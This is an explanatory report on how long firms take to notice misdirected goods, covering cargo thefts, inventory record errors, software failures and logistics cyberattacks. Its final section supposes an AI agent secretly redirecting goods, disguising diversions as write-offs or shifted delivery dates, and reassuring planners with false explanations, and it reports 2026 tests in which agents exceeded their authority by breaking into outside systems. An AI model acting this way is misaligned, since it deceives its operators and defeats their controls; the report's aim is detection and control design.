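| Appointment | Monday, 8 a.m. | Yes | No | No |
| Proof of delivery | Monday afternoon | Yes, unless forged | No | No |
| Receiving scan | Monday afternoon | Yes, if someone checks for overdue orders | Only if staff compare it with the order | No |
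| Invoice match | Thursday of the next week | Yes | Yes, as a billing dispute | No |
| Stock count | Up to three months later | No | No | No |
| Audit | Up to a year later | If sampled | If sampled | Unlikely |

If a whole load disappears, the firm notices after a few hours through tracking, or after about two and a half days through the missed appointment. If nobody asks about the load until the invoice arrives, it takes nearly two weeks. The stock count doesn't reveal the loss, because Bristol never added the kettles to its records.

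The 200 missing kettles are harder to recognize as a theft. Bristol has signed for 1,800 and the supplier has billed for 2,000, so each company has paperwork that supports its own number. The accounts staff may spend weeks arguing about a short shipment. Lemm says this kind of theft can go undetected for months. It could go undetected for longer at a warehouse that, to save time, records whatever quantity the supplier says it sent. The invoice would then match the receipt, and the first sign would be a stock count 200 short.

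The first six controls miss the Leeds mistake because the order itself is wrong, so the firm notices it when Bristol runs out, as in the earlier example. To find it, an auditor would have to pick that order and ask whether Leeds needed kettles.

### Two loads of tequila

In November 2024, two trucks left Laredo, Texas, for a warehouse in Pennsylvania, carrying 24,240 bottles for Santo Spirits, a tequila company co-founded by the television host Guy Fieri. According to the New York Times article *Who stole 24,240 bottles of Guy Fieri’s tequila?* (2024), the drivers were legitimate, but on the way they received new orders from someone they assumed was in charge and delivered the tequila to Los Angeles instead.

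CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year* gives the days of the week, and The Spirits Business and the Times article give some of the dates. Together they suggest this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, November 6 | The tequila doesn't arrive. Santo's logistics company reports a slight mechanical delay. |
| Friday, November 8 | The logistics company forwards a video of a broken-down truck and a promise to deliver on Monday. |
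| November 9–10 | The logistics company notices suspicious behavior. |
| Monday, November 11 | Santo receives an email saying that the truck is within a couple of miles of its warehouse. |
| Tuesday, November 12 | The Laredo police receive a report of the theft. |
| Thursday, November 14 | Santo learns of the theft, according to The Spirits Business. |

The accounts are not fully consistent. If the logistics company was suspicious over the weekend, it is odd that Santo still received a reassuring email on Monday. CBS News also suggests that Santo's chief executive, Dan Butkus, realized the loads were missing soon after that email, not on Thursday. Counting from the due date, the logistics company took three or four days to become suspicious, and Santo took five to eight days to learn of the loss. The actual delays were longer, because the trucks had left their route before the due date.

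The appointment control worked, since everyone knew on Wednesday that the tequila was late. Tracking failed because false location data showed the truck near Washington, D.C., where a truck on its way to Pennsylvania should have been. The thieves supplied that data, the false video and the false story about repairs, so the logistics company had several pieces of evidence that seemed to agree but all came from the same source.

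Butkus told CBS News that he wasn't alarmed on Friday because such delays aren't uncommon. That was a reasonable reaction. Suppose a company receives 200 loads a week, 5% of them arrive at least a day late, and thieves take one load a year. It has about 520 late loads a year, and one of them is a theft. An employee who called the police about every late truck would almost always be wrong. She needs an easy way to check the explanation for a delay, preferably without relying on the person who gave it.

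Police recovered about 11,000 bottles a few weeks later, after detectives traced one of the drivers. They never found the other truckload.

### A second source of location data

*From Silence to Delivery*, published by the Transportation Intermediaries Association, a trade group for freight brokers, describes a case in which a broker had such a check. A carrier picked up a load on Saturday, June 20, that was due on Monday. Shortly after loading, tracking showed the driver near Atlanta, far from the expected route. The carrier blamed mechanical trouble, then shut off the tracking and stopped answering calls.

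The broker obtained a separate location record from the truck's electronic logging device, which records driving hours. This record never showed the truck near the supplier's warehouse, which contradicted the carrier's story. The broker threatened to go to the police, and the carrier delivered the load on Friday, four days late.

The broker became suspicious before the load was due, whereas the tequila's owner was still waiting days after its delivery date. But the broker's load still wasn't recovered quickly, and the account doesn't establish that the carrier meant to steal it. A trade group is also more likely to publish cases where a broker's vigilance helped.

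Theft by employees can avoid most of these checks. Southern Glazer's, a drinks distributor, told Texas regulators that a store had hundreds of cases that the company had no record of selling or delivering to it. The regulators found that the store manager had bought them from one of the distributor's drivers, according to TABC (2022), the state's alcohol agency. They recovered 378 cases worth more than $34,000, but the distributor estimated that its total losses could exceed $278,000, about eight times as much, so the thefts had probably been going on for some time. Distributors don't normally count their customers' stock, so a mismatch with their sales records could go unnoticed.

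### How much theft involves impostors?

CargoNet, a theft-reporting network owned by the data company Verisk, recorded 3,594 supply-chain crimes in the United States and Canada in 2025, including 2,646 confirmed cargo thefts (Verisk, 2026). The number of crimes hardly changed from 2024, but estimated losses rose 60%, to nearly $725 million, as thieves chose more valuable shipments.

The annual report doesn't give the share due to impersonated carriers. The closest category is "fictitious pickups", in which criminals obtain a shipment by deception. Fictitious pickups made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026).

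Total incidents fell by a third, to 547, so the number of fictitious pickups probably fell slightly, from about 147 to 137. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) describes these pickups as "on the rise", but only their share rose, because other kinds of theft fell faster. The second quarter was similar, with 158 fictitious pickups compared with 165 a year earlier, according to Verisk (2026).

Over a longer period, deception has become more common. Short and Murray (2025), in *The Fight Against Cargo Theft*, report CargoNet data showing that "strategic theft", which covers various kinds of fraud, grew from 2.2% of thefts in 2018 to 25% in 2023. Strategic theft includes more than impersonation, so the 25% figures for 2023 and late 2026 don't show that impersonation has stayed level.

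Verisk expects thieves to focus more on misdirecting shipments that legitimate carriers are already hauling. In April, the FBI (2026) warned that criminals had gained access to brokers' and carriers' computer systems and were redirecting deliveries. Vetting the carrier doesn't prevent this, because the company and its driver may be genuine. The false information is in the delivery instructions, as it was when the drivers took Santo's tequila to Los Angeles.

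### What the theft data can't measure

Industry estimates of detection time range from days to months. Cargo owners may not know for days that an impostor has collected their goods, according to Fortune (2015). Short and Murray write that some remotely organized thefts take weeks to detect, and Lemm says thefts hidden by altered paperwork take months. These estimates are for different crimes, and none of these sources gives a distribution of measured detection times.

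Some impostors are detected much sooner. Lemm describes legitimate drivers who arrive at a warehouse and find that someone else has already taken the load. This can expose the impostor the same day, but only if the broker had also booked a real carrier, because otherwise no second driver arrives.

CargoNet's totals suggest that companies report some incidents late. CargoNet closes each quarter's initial count about four weeks after the quarter ends. Verisk's percentages imply about 787 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, 677 in the second and 547 in the third, or about 2,011 in all. But CargoNet's total for the nine months was 2,072. Companies probably reported the other 60 or so after the cutoffs. If so, about 4% of the incidents from the first half of the year reached CargoNet at least four weeks after the quarter ended.

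This measures reporting, though, and a company may know about a theft for weeks before it tells CargoNet. In a survey by Short and Murray's institute, 82.2% of trucking companies said they reported every theft to the police, but almost 9% said they never reported thefts, according to CCJ's *Cargo theft costs trucking $18 million per day, most loads never recovered*.

Even a perfect reporting system would often lack the time at which a theft happened. Spear (2025), who heads the American Trucking Associations, told Congress that victims may not know where or when a theft took place. He also said that in "straight" thefts, where thieves physically take the goods, companies almost always discover the loss on delivery. That is plausible when part of a load is missing, but a driver whose whole trailer has gone will usually notice before delivery. Both Spear and Lemm were asking Congress for a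 law against organized theft, so they had a reason to emphasize how hard such theft is to detect.

Delay probably makes recovery harder. Fortune (2026) reports that stolen freight has often disappeared into a distant black market by the time anyone discovers the theft. Spear cites the survey's finding that trucking companies never recover 73.5% of their stolen cargo. A dataset that included detection times would show how much the odds of recovery improve when thefts are detected sooner.

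### Wrong records with no thief

A company can also lose track of goods that are still in the building. A clerk might scan one flavor of soup twice instead of scanning two flavors, or put a box on the wrong shelf. The total number of items is right, but the ordering program has the wrong stock count for one or more products.

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in error and stores for 2.7%, which suggests that a few badly run stores weren't the main cause. Better auditing was associated with fewer errors.

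Newer evidence isn't directly comparable. ECR Group, which works with retailers, cites earlier research that found error rates between 65% and 80%. Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record* describes a more recent study of about 24,000 products in 11 British grocery stores, which treats audits as a way to increase sales. The article mainly criticizes retailers for buying sophisticated ordering software but rarely using it to check the stock figure it starts from.

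The errors can begin before goods reach a store. At one large electronics retailer, 25% of products had inaccurate records before a new store opened, according to Supply Chain Management Review. Researchers suspected that the errors came from the warehouse. If they were right, a store that relied on the warehouse's figures would have opened with the same errors in its own records.

### How long a wrong record can last

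The direction of the error affects how soon anyone notices. If the record shows no kettles but ten are in the back room, the program orders more, and someone eventually has to find space for them. That is how the baristas in Stockholm noticed Mona's tomatoes. If the record shows ten kettles but the shelf is empty, the program doesn't reorder, and there are no sales to correct the record.

A program can look for items that have unexpectedly stopped selling. Suppose a store sells an average of two kettles a day, and purchases are random and independent. The probability of selling none for three days is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so an empty shelf is a better explanation than chance. But a spare part that sells once every ten days on average would have to go 60 days without a sale to provide equally strong evidence.

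A store with 20,000 correctly stocked products would still get about 50 false alarms each time it ran the test at that threshold. Staff have to check those shelves, and they may stop looking carefully if most of the alarms are false.

Regular counts limit how long an error can go unnoticed. If staff count a product every 90 days and errors happen at random times, an error lasts 45 days on average when nothing else reveals it. Counting every 30 days reduces that to 15 days but triples the work. Retailers therefore tend to count valuable or fast-selling products more often, so errors last longest for cheap, slow-selling products.

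Retailers also report shrink, which is stock that appears in their records but not in a physical count. It includes losses from paperwork mistakes and damage as well as theft. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, put average shrink at 1.6% of sales in 2022 and left the measure out of its 2024 report.

The 1.6% is consistent with the finding that 65% of records were wrong. A record that is off by one kettle counts as wrong, however many are on the shelf. If one store has five more kettles than its record shows and another has five fewer, both records are wrong but the errors cancel out in the company's total, so shrink can be low even when many shelves are empty.

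### Nike's orders, 2000 to 2001

When planning software orders the wrong goods, they can still arrive at the correct address. In June 2000, Nike began using new demand-planning software from i2 Technologies. The software ordered too many of some slow-selling shoes and too few of some popular ones. The factories, trucks and warehouses then followed those orders, so every delivery could match its paperwork.

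Christopher Koch's *Nike Rebounds*, a 2004 article in CIO magazine, describes software that was slow, crashed because Nike gave it so many products to handle, and didn't work well with the company's older systems. Nike's staff found the faults and developed workarounds within months. But Nike ordered shoes from its factories about half a year before they reached shops, so by then many of the wrong orders were already in production.

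Nike told investors in late February 2001 that its sales and profit would fall short. It put the lost sales at about $100 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue, and its share price fell by about a fifth. Nike blamed i2's software, and i2 replied that Nike had customized it too heavily and introduced it too quickly.

Even a short detection lag can be expensive because of the time between order and delivery. Suppose a program orders 500 too many kettles every week and delivery takes ten weeks. If the retailer notices only when the first shipment arrives, it has already ordered 5,000 surplus kettles. If a planner catches the error after two weeks, the surplus is 1,000, or less if the supplier accepts a cancellation. Nike's $100 million includes damage from before anyone could have noticed, so a slow response accounts for at most part of it.

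### Target Canada's product data

Staff at Target Canada saw problems before the first store opened. The American retailer was entering a new country with new software, and employees had to enter details of tens of thousands of products in a hurry. The fullest account is Joe Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* (Canadian Business, 2016), which is based largely on interviews with former employees.

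Some employees typed in inches where the system used centimeters, or swapped a product's width and length. Other records lacked the codes that customs officials needed. Shipments from overseas stalled, and products didn't fit into containers as planned. When Target investigated, it estimated that about 30% of the data was accurate, compared with 98% or 99% in its American system.

About a month before Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013, senior staff met to discuss whether the company was ready. They knew about serious problems, but the company went ahead. A delay would have been expensive because Target had taken over many store leases. Goods then piled up in the warehouses while store shelves stayed empty, and employees had to stop other work to check the product data by hand.

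One of the company's performance measures made the shortages harder to see. Managers judged some analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock. If an analyst switched off automatic replenishment for a product, the system no longer reported it as out of stock. Some analysts did this deliberately, so headquarters received better figures even though store shelves were empty. Target later discovered the practice and restricted access to the switch.

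Target announced in January 2015 that it would close all 133 of its Canadian stores, and it expected a pretax loss of about $5.4 billion that quarter from leaving the country. Bad data can't account for the whole loss, because customers also complained about prices and some stores were in poor locations. There is no reliable estimate of how much Target would have saved by postponing the opening until it had corrected the data.

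### Noticing and acting

The detection lag ends when a responsible person learns of the problem, but the cost can keep growing. The cases differ most in what happened after that.

| Problem | When someone learned of it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted tequila | 3 to 8 days after the due date, depending on the company | Police recovered almost half within weeks |
| Wrong stock record | At the next count, unless sales or a shelf check reveal it sooner | Staff can usually correct it the same day |
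| Nike's faulty orders | Within months | Factories had already started on the shoes |
| Target Canada's faulty data | Before the first store opened | The company opened anyway and announced less than two years later that it would close |

An ordinary stock error may take longer to discover than a stolen truckload, but it is much easier to fix. Giving someone the authority to delay the opening would have helped Target Canada more than checking more often. Nike could have limited the damage by running the new software on a few products first, while people kept ordering the rest the old way.

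## What have cyberattacks and outages shown about dependence on logistics software?

When logistics software stops, goods usually stop within hours, even though the trucks, ships and shelves are undamaged. After the main cyberattacks since 2017, companies got some goods moving again within days, often by hand, but took between two days and almost seven weeks to restore their main services. These incidents are much weaker evidence about quiet tampering, because users soon notice when a system halts. The few documented cases of tampering were discovered mainly because food thawed or containers disappeared.

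### Maersk in 2017

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya reached the shipping company Maersk through Ukrainian accounting software. Maersk contained it the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Cost World’s Biggest Container Shipping Line up to $300M* (2017). To do so, it had to shut down systems at its shipping line, Maersk Line; its port operator, APM Terminals; and Damco, which arranged transport for other firms. These businesses exchanged data with one another and with partners around the world, so the malware could have spread further. Recovery took until July 9, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017).

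SiliconANGLE's *Shipping giant Maesrk says NotPetya attack cost it up to $300M* reports that the NotPetya attack didn't stop any of Maersk's ships. It caused problems on land, because terminal staff need to know which containers are on a ship and where each one goes next. Computer Weekly reports congestion at some of APM Terminals' 76 ports, including ones in Denmark, India, Spain, the United States and the Netherlands. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired describes trucks lining up outside a terminal in New Jersey and staff taking bookings through personal email and WhatsApp.

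Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and that volume had dropped by only 20%. If he was right, people moved about 80% of the usual cargo with improvised methods. According to Greenberg, a chance power cut had disconnected Maersk's office in Ghana before the malware arrived, which preserved the only intact copy of a directory the company needed to rebuild its network.

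Chief executive Søren Skou later put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, Supply Chain Dive reports. Maersk Line made $220 million that quarter, and Skou said it would otherwise have made $450 million to $500 million. If his estimate of a normal quarter was right, most of the damage was at Maersk Line. Damco's profit fell by 140%, but that was a drop of only about $21 million.

The same malware hit TNT Express, a courier owned by FedEx. A month later, TNT still had widespread delays because employees were doing tasks manually, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*. Both companies improvised, so the difference in disruption probably depended more on how quickly each rebuilt its systems.

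### Ten incidents compared

| Incident | What stopped | Time until it returned | Cost, by the company's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Systems at three businesses | 12 days | $250–300 million |
| Expeditors, 2022 | Most systems worldwide | About 3 weeks | "Material", no early figure |
| Port of Nagoya, 2023 | Container deliveries by truck | 2 days | Not published |
| DP World Australia, 2023 | Container movements at four ports | 3 days, plus a week to clear the backlog | Not published |
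| Blue Yonder, 2024 | Hosted planning and warehouse software | Varied by customer | Not published |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Online clothing and home orders | 46 days | About £300 million in profit, before insurance |
| UNFI, 2025 | Electronic ordering and invoicing | About 3 weeks | $350–400 million in sales |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 (no attacker) | Cloud services in one region | About 15 hours | Not published |
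| CEVA Logistics, 2026 | Systems at eight warehouses | Partly within a week | Not published |
| Ahold Delhaize, 2026 | Distribution centers and online orders | 4 days for store deliveries, 11 for online orders | €75–100 million in profit |

The costs aren't directly comparable, and a company's results can hide the damage. Expeditors, a freight forwarder that arranges shipments in more than 100 countries, discovered a cyberattack on February 20, 2022. Expeditors (2022) announced that it had shut down most of its systems and had limited ability to arrange shipments or customs clearance. Freight booking, tracking and order management probably suffered too, according to FreightWaves' *Expeditors outlines severity of cyberattack, partially resumes operations*. GeekWire reports that the company warned investors of a "material adverse impact".

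Yet Expeditors' revenue that quarter rose 46%, to $4.66 billion, and its net earnings improved. FreightWaves' *Expeditors outperforms Q1 forecasts despite being hobbled by cyberattack* (2022) describes how port congestion kept freight rates far above normal, so the attack could have cost Expeditors a great deal even though its earnings rose.

Early damage estimates can also be much too low. Three days into the attack on Ahold Delhaize, which owns the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn, outside experts put the damage at at least €10 million, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn krijgt bevoorrading weer op gang, versproducten volgen later* (2026). Three weeks later, the company expected to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit. The later figures cover the whole group and a longer period but exclude further costs for responding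 to the attack and repairing systems, according to Gore-Langton's *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (2026).

At the midpoints of those ranges, each €100 of lost sales cost Ahold about €39 in profit. The group normally earns about €4 on €100 of sales, judging by the margin in trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026). A supermarket still has to pay staff and rent when its shelves are empty, so a short outage can be expensive.

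### A short stop and a long backlog

DP World Australia's terminals handle about 40% of the goods entering and leaving the country. The company shut down its systems at 10 a.m. on Friday, November 10, 2023, leaving about 30,000 containers stuck, according to *DP World hack strands 30,000 shipping containers* (Wiggins, Bonyhady and colleagues, 2023). *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (DW, 2023) reports that the terminals reopened the following Monday.

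Ships could still dock and unload with little delay, but imports spent up to 60% longer at some ports, according to *Cyberattack Impedes Port Operations throughout Australia*, which uses data from its publisher, the tracking company project44. By Tuesday, DP World had moved fewer than 5,400 containers and had about 25,000 left to move. Strikes also slowed the work, according to Insurance Journal's *Port Operator DP World Chips Away at Freight Backlog* (2023). Rappler reports that the company cleared the backlog by November 20, ten days after the shutdown.

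The backlog outlasted the shutdown because a terminal can clear waiting containers only with its spare capacity. Suppose a terminal normally moves 4,000 containers a day and can move at most 5,000. A three-day stop leaves 12,000 containers waiting. Because new ones keep arriving at the usual rate, the terminal can reduce the backlog by only 1,000 a day, so catching up takes 12 days. If its maximum were 4,400 a day, catching up would take 30 days, so running close to the limit is efficient in normal times but slows recovery.

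### One failure, many customers

If one retailer's software fails, customers can shop elsewhere, but that is harder if its competitors use the same software. Suppose two supermarkets in a town each have a 1% chance of an outage in any month. If their systems are independent, the chance that both have an outage in the same month is 0.01%. If both depend on one vendor and every outage starts there, the chance is 1%, which is 100 times as high.

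One system controlled all the container terminals at the Port of Nagoya, which handles about 10% of Japan's trade, according to Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* (2023) and The Maritime Executive. Workers discovered a cyberattack at about 6:30 a.m. on July 4, 2023, when they couldn't start the system. Trucks backed up outside, ASIS International's *Japans Busiest Port Restarts Operations* reports, and no other terminal in the port could take them.

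Toyota couldn't ship parts through Nagoya, but its factories kept running. It did plan to pause a packing line for export parts on the Friday, according to BeyondMachines (2023). MCAC's *Japan’s largest port hit with ransomware attack* reports that the port stopped taking containers by truck for only two days. The incident therefore doesn't show how Toyota's factories would have coped with a stoppage as long as Maersk's.

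Blue Yonder sells planning and warehouse software to many retailers. In November 2024, ransomware hit the systems it hosts for customers, and the effects depended on what each customer used the software for. Starbucks managers had to track employees' hours manually, but coffee deliveries continued. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, used the software in its fresh food and produce warehouses, and its deliveries to stores suffered even though it had a backup. Sainsbury's, a rival chain that also used Blue Yonder, said it had contingency processes.

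The cyberattack on CEVA Logistics in August 2026 affected only eight of its more than 1,000 warehouses, but those eight served several retailers. 中财网's *Ceva欧洲8仓库遭网络攻击 大批零售商发货严重延迟* (2026) reports that the Dutch online store bol stopped exchanging data with CEVA and took some products off its site. The department store De Bijenkorf warned of slower orders, returns and refunds. Some services were running again within a week, although CEVA was still dealing with the attack on August 12, according to Henry-Fellows's *CEVA Logistics continues grappling with cyber attack* (2026). TechRadar's *The CEVA Logistics data breach is having major knock-on effects across Europe* reports that Valve, the video game company, said the breach had exposed delivery information.

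### Lettuce and air conditioners

Stores hold so little fresh food that shoppers notice shortages of it much sooner than shortages of durable goods. On October 12, 2026, a day after the disruption began, Albert Heijn expected frozen food, bread and long-life products to stay better stocked than fruit and vegetables, according to Dagblad010's *Albert Heijn waarschuwt voor lege schappen in supermarkten* (2026). The supermarket chain resumed deliveries of long-life products first. By October 15, it had also fully resumed fresh deliveries, according to The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn shops resume regular services after major disruptions* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Nog altijd lege schappen bij Albert Heijn, maar leveringen komen op gang* (2026) reports that reporters still found gaps in the fruit, vegetable and dairy sections that day.

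Albert Heijn's stores stayed open throughout the cyber outage, but its home deliveries stopped. *Albert Heijn resumes online deliveries after cyber outage* (Best, 2026) reports that they resumed on October 23. A store can sell whatever is on the shelf, but an online order needs accurate stock records, a delivery slot and a route before anyone starts picking it.

UNFI, the main distributor for the American chain Whole Foods, shut down its systems in June 2025 after a cyberattack, and some grocery shelves emptied within days. It restored electronic ordering and invoicing about three weeks after the attack. The company later estimated that the attack had cost it sales and reduced its net income by $50 million to $60 million.

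Delays to durable goods mostly postpone sales, as long as customers wait. The delayed imports at DP World's terminals included air conditioners, furniture and video games, according to The Conversation, and the exports included meat, dairy products and fruit. An air conditioner that arrives ten days late may still sell, although possibly after a heat wave, but fruit loses much of its value in that time.

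### Working on paper

IO+'s *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026) argues that firms should be ready to switch quickly to a simpler, more analog way of working. After the April 2025 cyberattack on Marks and Spencer, the company's general counsel, Nick Folland, told British MPs that businesses should be able to operate with pen and paper for a while.

Marks and Spencer kept selling food, but manual work led to more waste and higher logistics costs. Manual work also couldn't replace online ordering for clothing and home goods, which the company stopped on April 25 and resumed on June 10. Albert Heijn's online outage was less than a quarter as long. The difference may be because Ahold shut down systems as a precaution, while Marks and Spencer had to recover from ransomware, but neither company has published enough detail for a careful comparison.

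Paper backups are most useful when they contain the information that was stored in the software. In many large warehouses, software puts each pallet in any convenient space, so staff don't know where particular goods are. Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 pallets and moves 1,500 of them a day. If the system failed, a list printed the night before would still be right for at least 85% of the pallets. Without a list, staff would have to search the aisles. If automated cranes handle the pallets, even an accurate list doesn't help unless someone can operate the cranes without the main system.

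No study seems to compare firms that had practiced manual procedures with similar firms that had not. Nearly all the affected companies found workarounds, and they rarely said publicly whether they had prepared them in advance or improvised them.

### Amazon's outage without an attacker

On October 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of about 15 hours. AWS later said that two automated processes for updating internet addresses had interfered with each other and left an important database service with a blank address record, which engineers had to repair by hand.

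The failure affected Amazon's own logistics as well as its cloud customers. CNBC cited Reddit posts in which workers said that internal systems had gone offline at many sites and that some workers had been told to wait in break rooms and loading areas. The posts don't show how many buildings stopped or how many packages were late. They suggest that the warehouses had no quick way to assign work without the software, or at least that managers preferred to wait.

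### Stopped systems and changed settings

When a warehouse system stops, hundreds of workers run out of instructions within minutes. But if someone changes one destination from Bristol to Leeds, every worker still has a task that looks normal. The cases above therefore show how much depends on the software, although not how quickly people would notice wrong instructions.

The attacks on Expeditors, DP World and Ahold don't show how quickly companies notice intruders. All three companies turned systems off themselves after detecting an attack, but the intruders had been inside for an unknown time before that. DP World noticed its intruders because of suspicious network traffic, but by then they had taken personal information about employees, according to the company's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2023).

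A series of attacks on supermarket refrigerators in late 2026 comes closer to tampering, because the equipment kept running with the wrong settings. On the night of October 11, intruders put freezers in about 400 French stores into defrost mode and kept them there. *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Intermarché's freezers stayed at 50°C for six hours and that managers found out when they opened the stores on Monday morning. Two stores in Alsace together lost €270,000 of goods. Most of the controllers came from one manufacturer, Danfoss, so this was also a failure of shared equipment.

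Similar attacks followed in seven countries on November 2, and some businesses noticed them sooner. At 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland, monitoring systems alerted staff, who took the affected food off sale. At a Dutch frozen-food warehouse, someone had raised the temperature from −20°C to −10°C, but the equipment supplier stepped in quickly, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026).

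In the Dutch case, a worker who opened the door could easily have missed the change, because food is still frozen at −10°C. A temperature alarm could catch it at once, but not if its reading were wrong or the intruders could also change the limit that triggers it.

### Containers that disappeared in Antwerp

The best-known covert intrusion in logistics took place at the port of Antwerp. In October 2013, the BBC reported, citing Europol, that drug traffickers had used hackers to get into the systems of at least two companies there from about June 2011. The traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in legitimate cargo from South America. They used the stolen data to locate the containers and get the security details needed to collect them, so they could send their own drivers before the owners' trucks arrived.

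Port workers noticed something was wrong long before the police ended the traffickers' operation, which lasted about two years. In 2012, entire containers disappeared without explanation. One of the companies then found the breach and installed a firewall, but the traffickers broke into its premises and planted devices that restored their access.

The Antwerp traffickers apparently didn't need to falsify any records. Accurate records were more useful to them, because a driver with the right code looks like any other driver. The case is therefore good evidence that intruders can misuse a logistics system for months without shutting it down, but weaker evidence about what happens when they alter its records. The thefts were also bound to attract attention eventually, because the owner of a stolen container will ask where it went.

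Europol estimated in 2023 that traffickers had since used stolen collection codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam. Much of the evidence came from encrypted phone services that police had broken into. A Dutch court convicted a man of hacking an Antwerp terminal's systems to help smugglers, partly on the basis of messages sent through one of those services, Sky ECC.

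In these cases, the main clues were missing containers and the smugglers' own messages. Neither would necessarily expose someone who altered a few records, took goods that nobody urgently needed and kept quiet. A firm might write off the missing goods as routine inventory loss, so the known cases can't show how often this happens.

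## Could an AI system redirect goods without people noticing promptly?

Software could probably send goods to the wrong building within a firm for weeks before anyone asked why. Sending them to an outsider is harder to hide, because a carrier has to haul them, someone has to receive them, and the firm isn't paid. There seems to be no public case of an AI system secretly diverting physical goods for its own aims, so the answer depends mostly on how firms' controls work. "Promptly" here means soon enough to cancel the order or get the goods back.

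### Four ways to redirect goods

| Redirection | Access the system needs | Who else has to act | What would probably reveal it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the firm's own sites | Create transfers or set destinations | Warehouse staff and a driver, doing their normal work | A shortage at the site that needed the goods |
| To an outsider | Release shipments and add or change an address | Warehouse staff, a carrier and a recipient | A missing payment or a missed delivery |
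| Buying the wrong goods | Issue purchase orders | A supplier, a carrier and a receiving clerk | Staff who have to store or use the goods |
| Delaying or favoring some customers | Set priorities or delivery dates | Nobody outside the normal process | Complaints, or a comparison between customers |

Suppose the software transfers 400 kettles from Bristol to Leeds every week. Bristol records 400 leaving and Leeds records 400 arriving, so staff counting the stock find nothing missing. The transfer isn't suspicious, since firms such as Walmart already reroute stock between stores automatically. The damage is usually small, because a truck can bring the kettles back. But the software could also transfer goods somewhere with weaker controls, such as a rented warehouse where staff count the stock once a year.

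When goods leave the firm, its records have to show why. If the software records a sale, the accounts staff will eventually look for the payment, but they won't if it records that the goods were damaged and thrown away. It is therefore risky to let the software both ship goods and write them off. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, moving inventory and correcting data were the two tasks that AI agents most often did without approval.

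An AI system would also need people to receive the redirected goods, though it may be able to hire them. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a debit card and $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco. Luna found contractors and hired staff, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), but the founders signed the lease. The people Luna hired could also see its mistakes, and one employee described its choice of stock as "very all over the place".

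Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, which made a mistaken purchase look like ordinary stock. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café in Stockholm. Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text the model could read at one time. According to Willison, the baristas put its odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". In a large warehouse, the napkins might fill one pallet space and go unnoticed.

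Changing customers' priority is the least visible redirection, because no goods go missing. Suppose 5% of orders normally arrive late, but the software lowers one region's priority and its rate rises to 7%. A customer who orders twice a month would need years to notice. The firm could notice quickly by comparing regions, because about 700 of every 10,000 orders from that region would be late instead of 500, and chance alone would typically change the number by only about 22. But if the software also promised the region later delivery dates, every order could arrive "on time", and a report on late deliveries would not reveal the change.

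### A faulty solver, a drifting network, an intruder and an agent

A solver with the wrong objective produces mistakes that staff can see. If someone enters a storage cost of zero for Leeds, the solver keeps sending goods there until it reaches the limit on space. It can't invent an address or reassure a suspicious planner, and staff can rerun it with the right cost to see what changes. The error could still last a long time if managers look only at the costs the solver calculates, because the incorrect zero makes those costs look low.

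A learned policy can go wrong more gradually. Suppose a chain of shops retrains its ordering network on recent sales every month and a half, the interval Alibaba aims for. If the network sends the Bristol shop slightly too few kettles, the shop sells fewer, and the next version is trained on those lower sales. Amazon's researchers used page views to correct for this, but a physical shop has none. If Bristol's deliveries fall by 3% at each retraining, they will be 22% lower after a year, but an alarm that goes off only when deliveries fall by 5% from one version to the next would miss this. Comparing deliveries with the previous year's would reveal the fall, as would keeping a few randomly chosen shops on a fixed ordering rule.

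An intruder is much more likely than a faulty solver to get goods to an outsider, because an intruder has an aim and often accomplices. The traffickers in Antwerp, for example, had drivers ready to collect the containers they had located. An intruder doesn't need advanced AI to do this.

A capable agent with its own aim could choose targets as an intruder does, but use access the firm had given it. It could keep every order below the spending limit and send a planner a plausible explanation for a late truck, as the tequila thieves did. Its reason for taking the goods is less clear. A program has little use for kettles but might be able to use computer chips, laboratory equipment or money, so the risk probably depends a lot on what the firm handles. The agent would also need people or robots to move the goods.

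### What carries over from the 2026 security tests

AI agents exceeded their authority in security tests in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents. These cases are only partly relevant to logistics, because the models were doing hacking exercises, a very different task from a purchasing agent's job of reordering goods. Anthropic's models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and it considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

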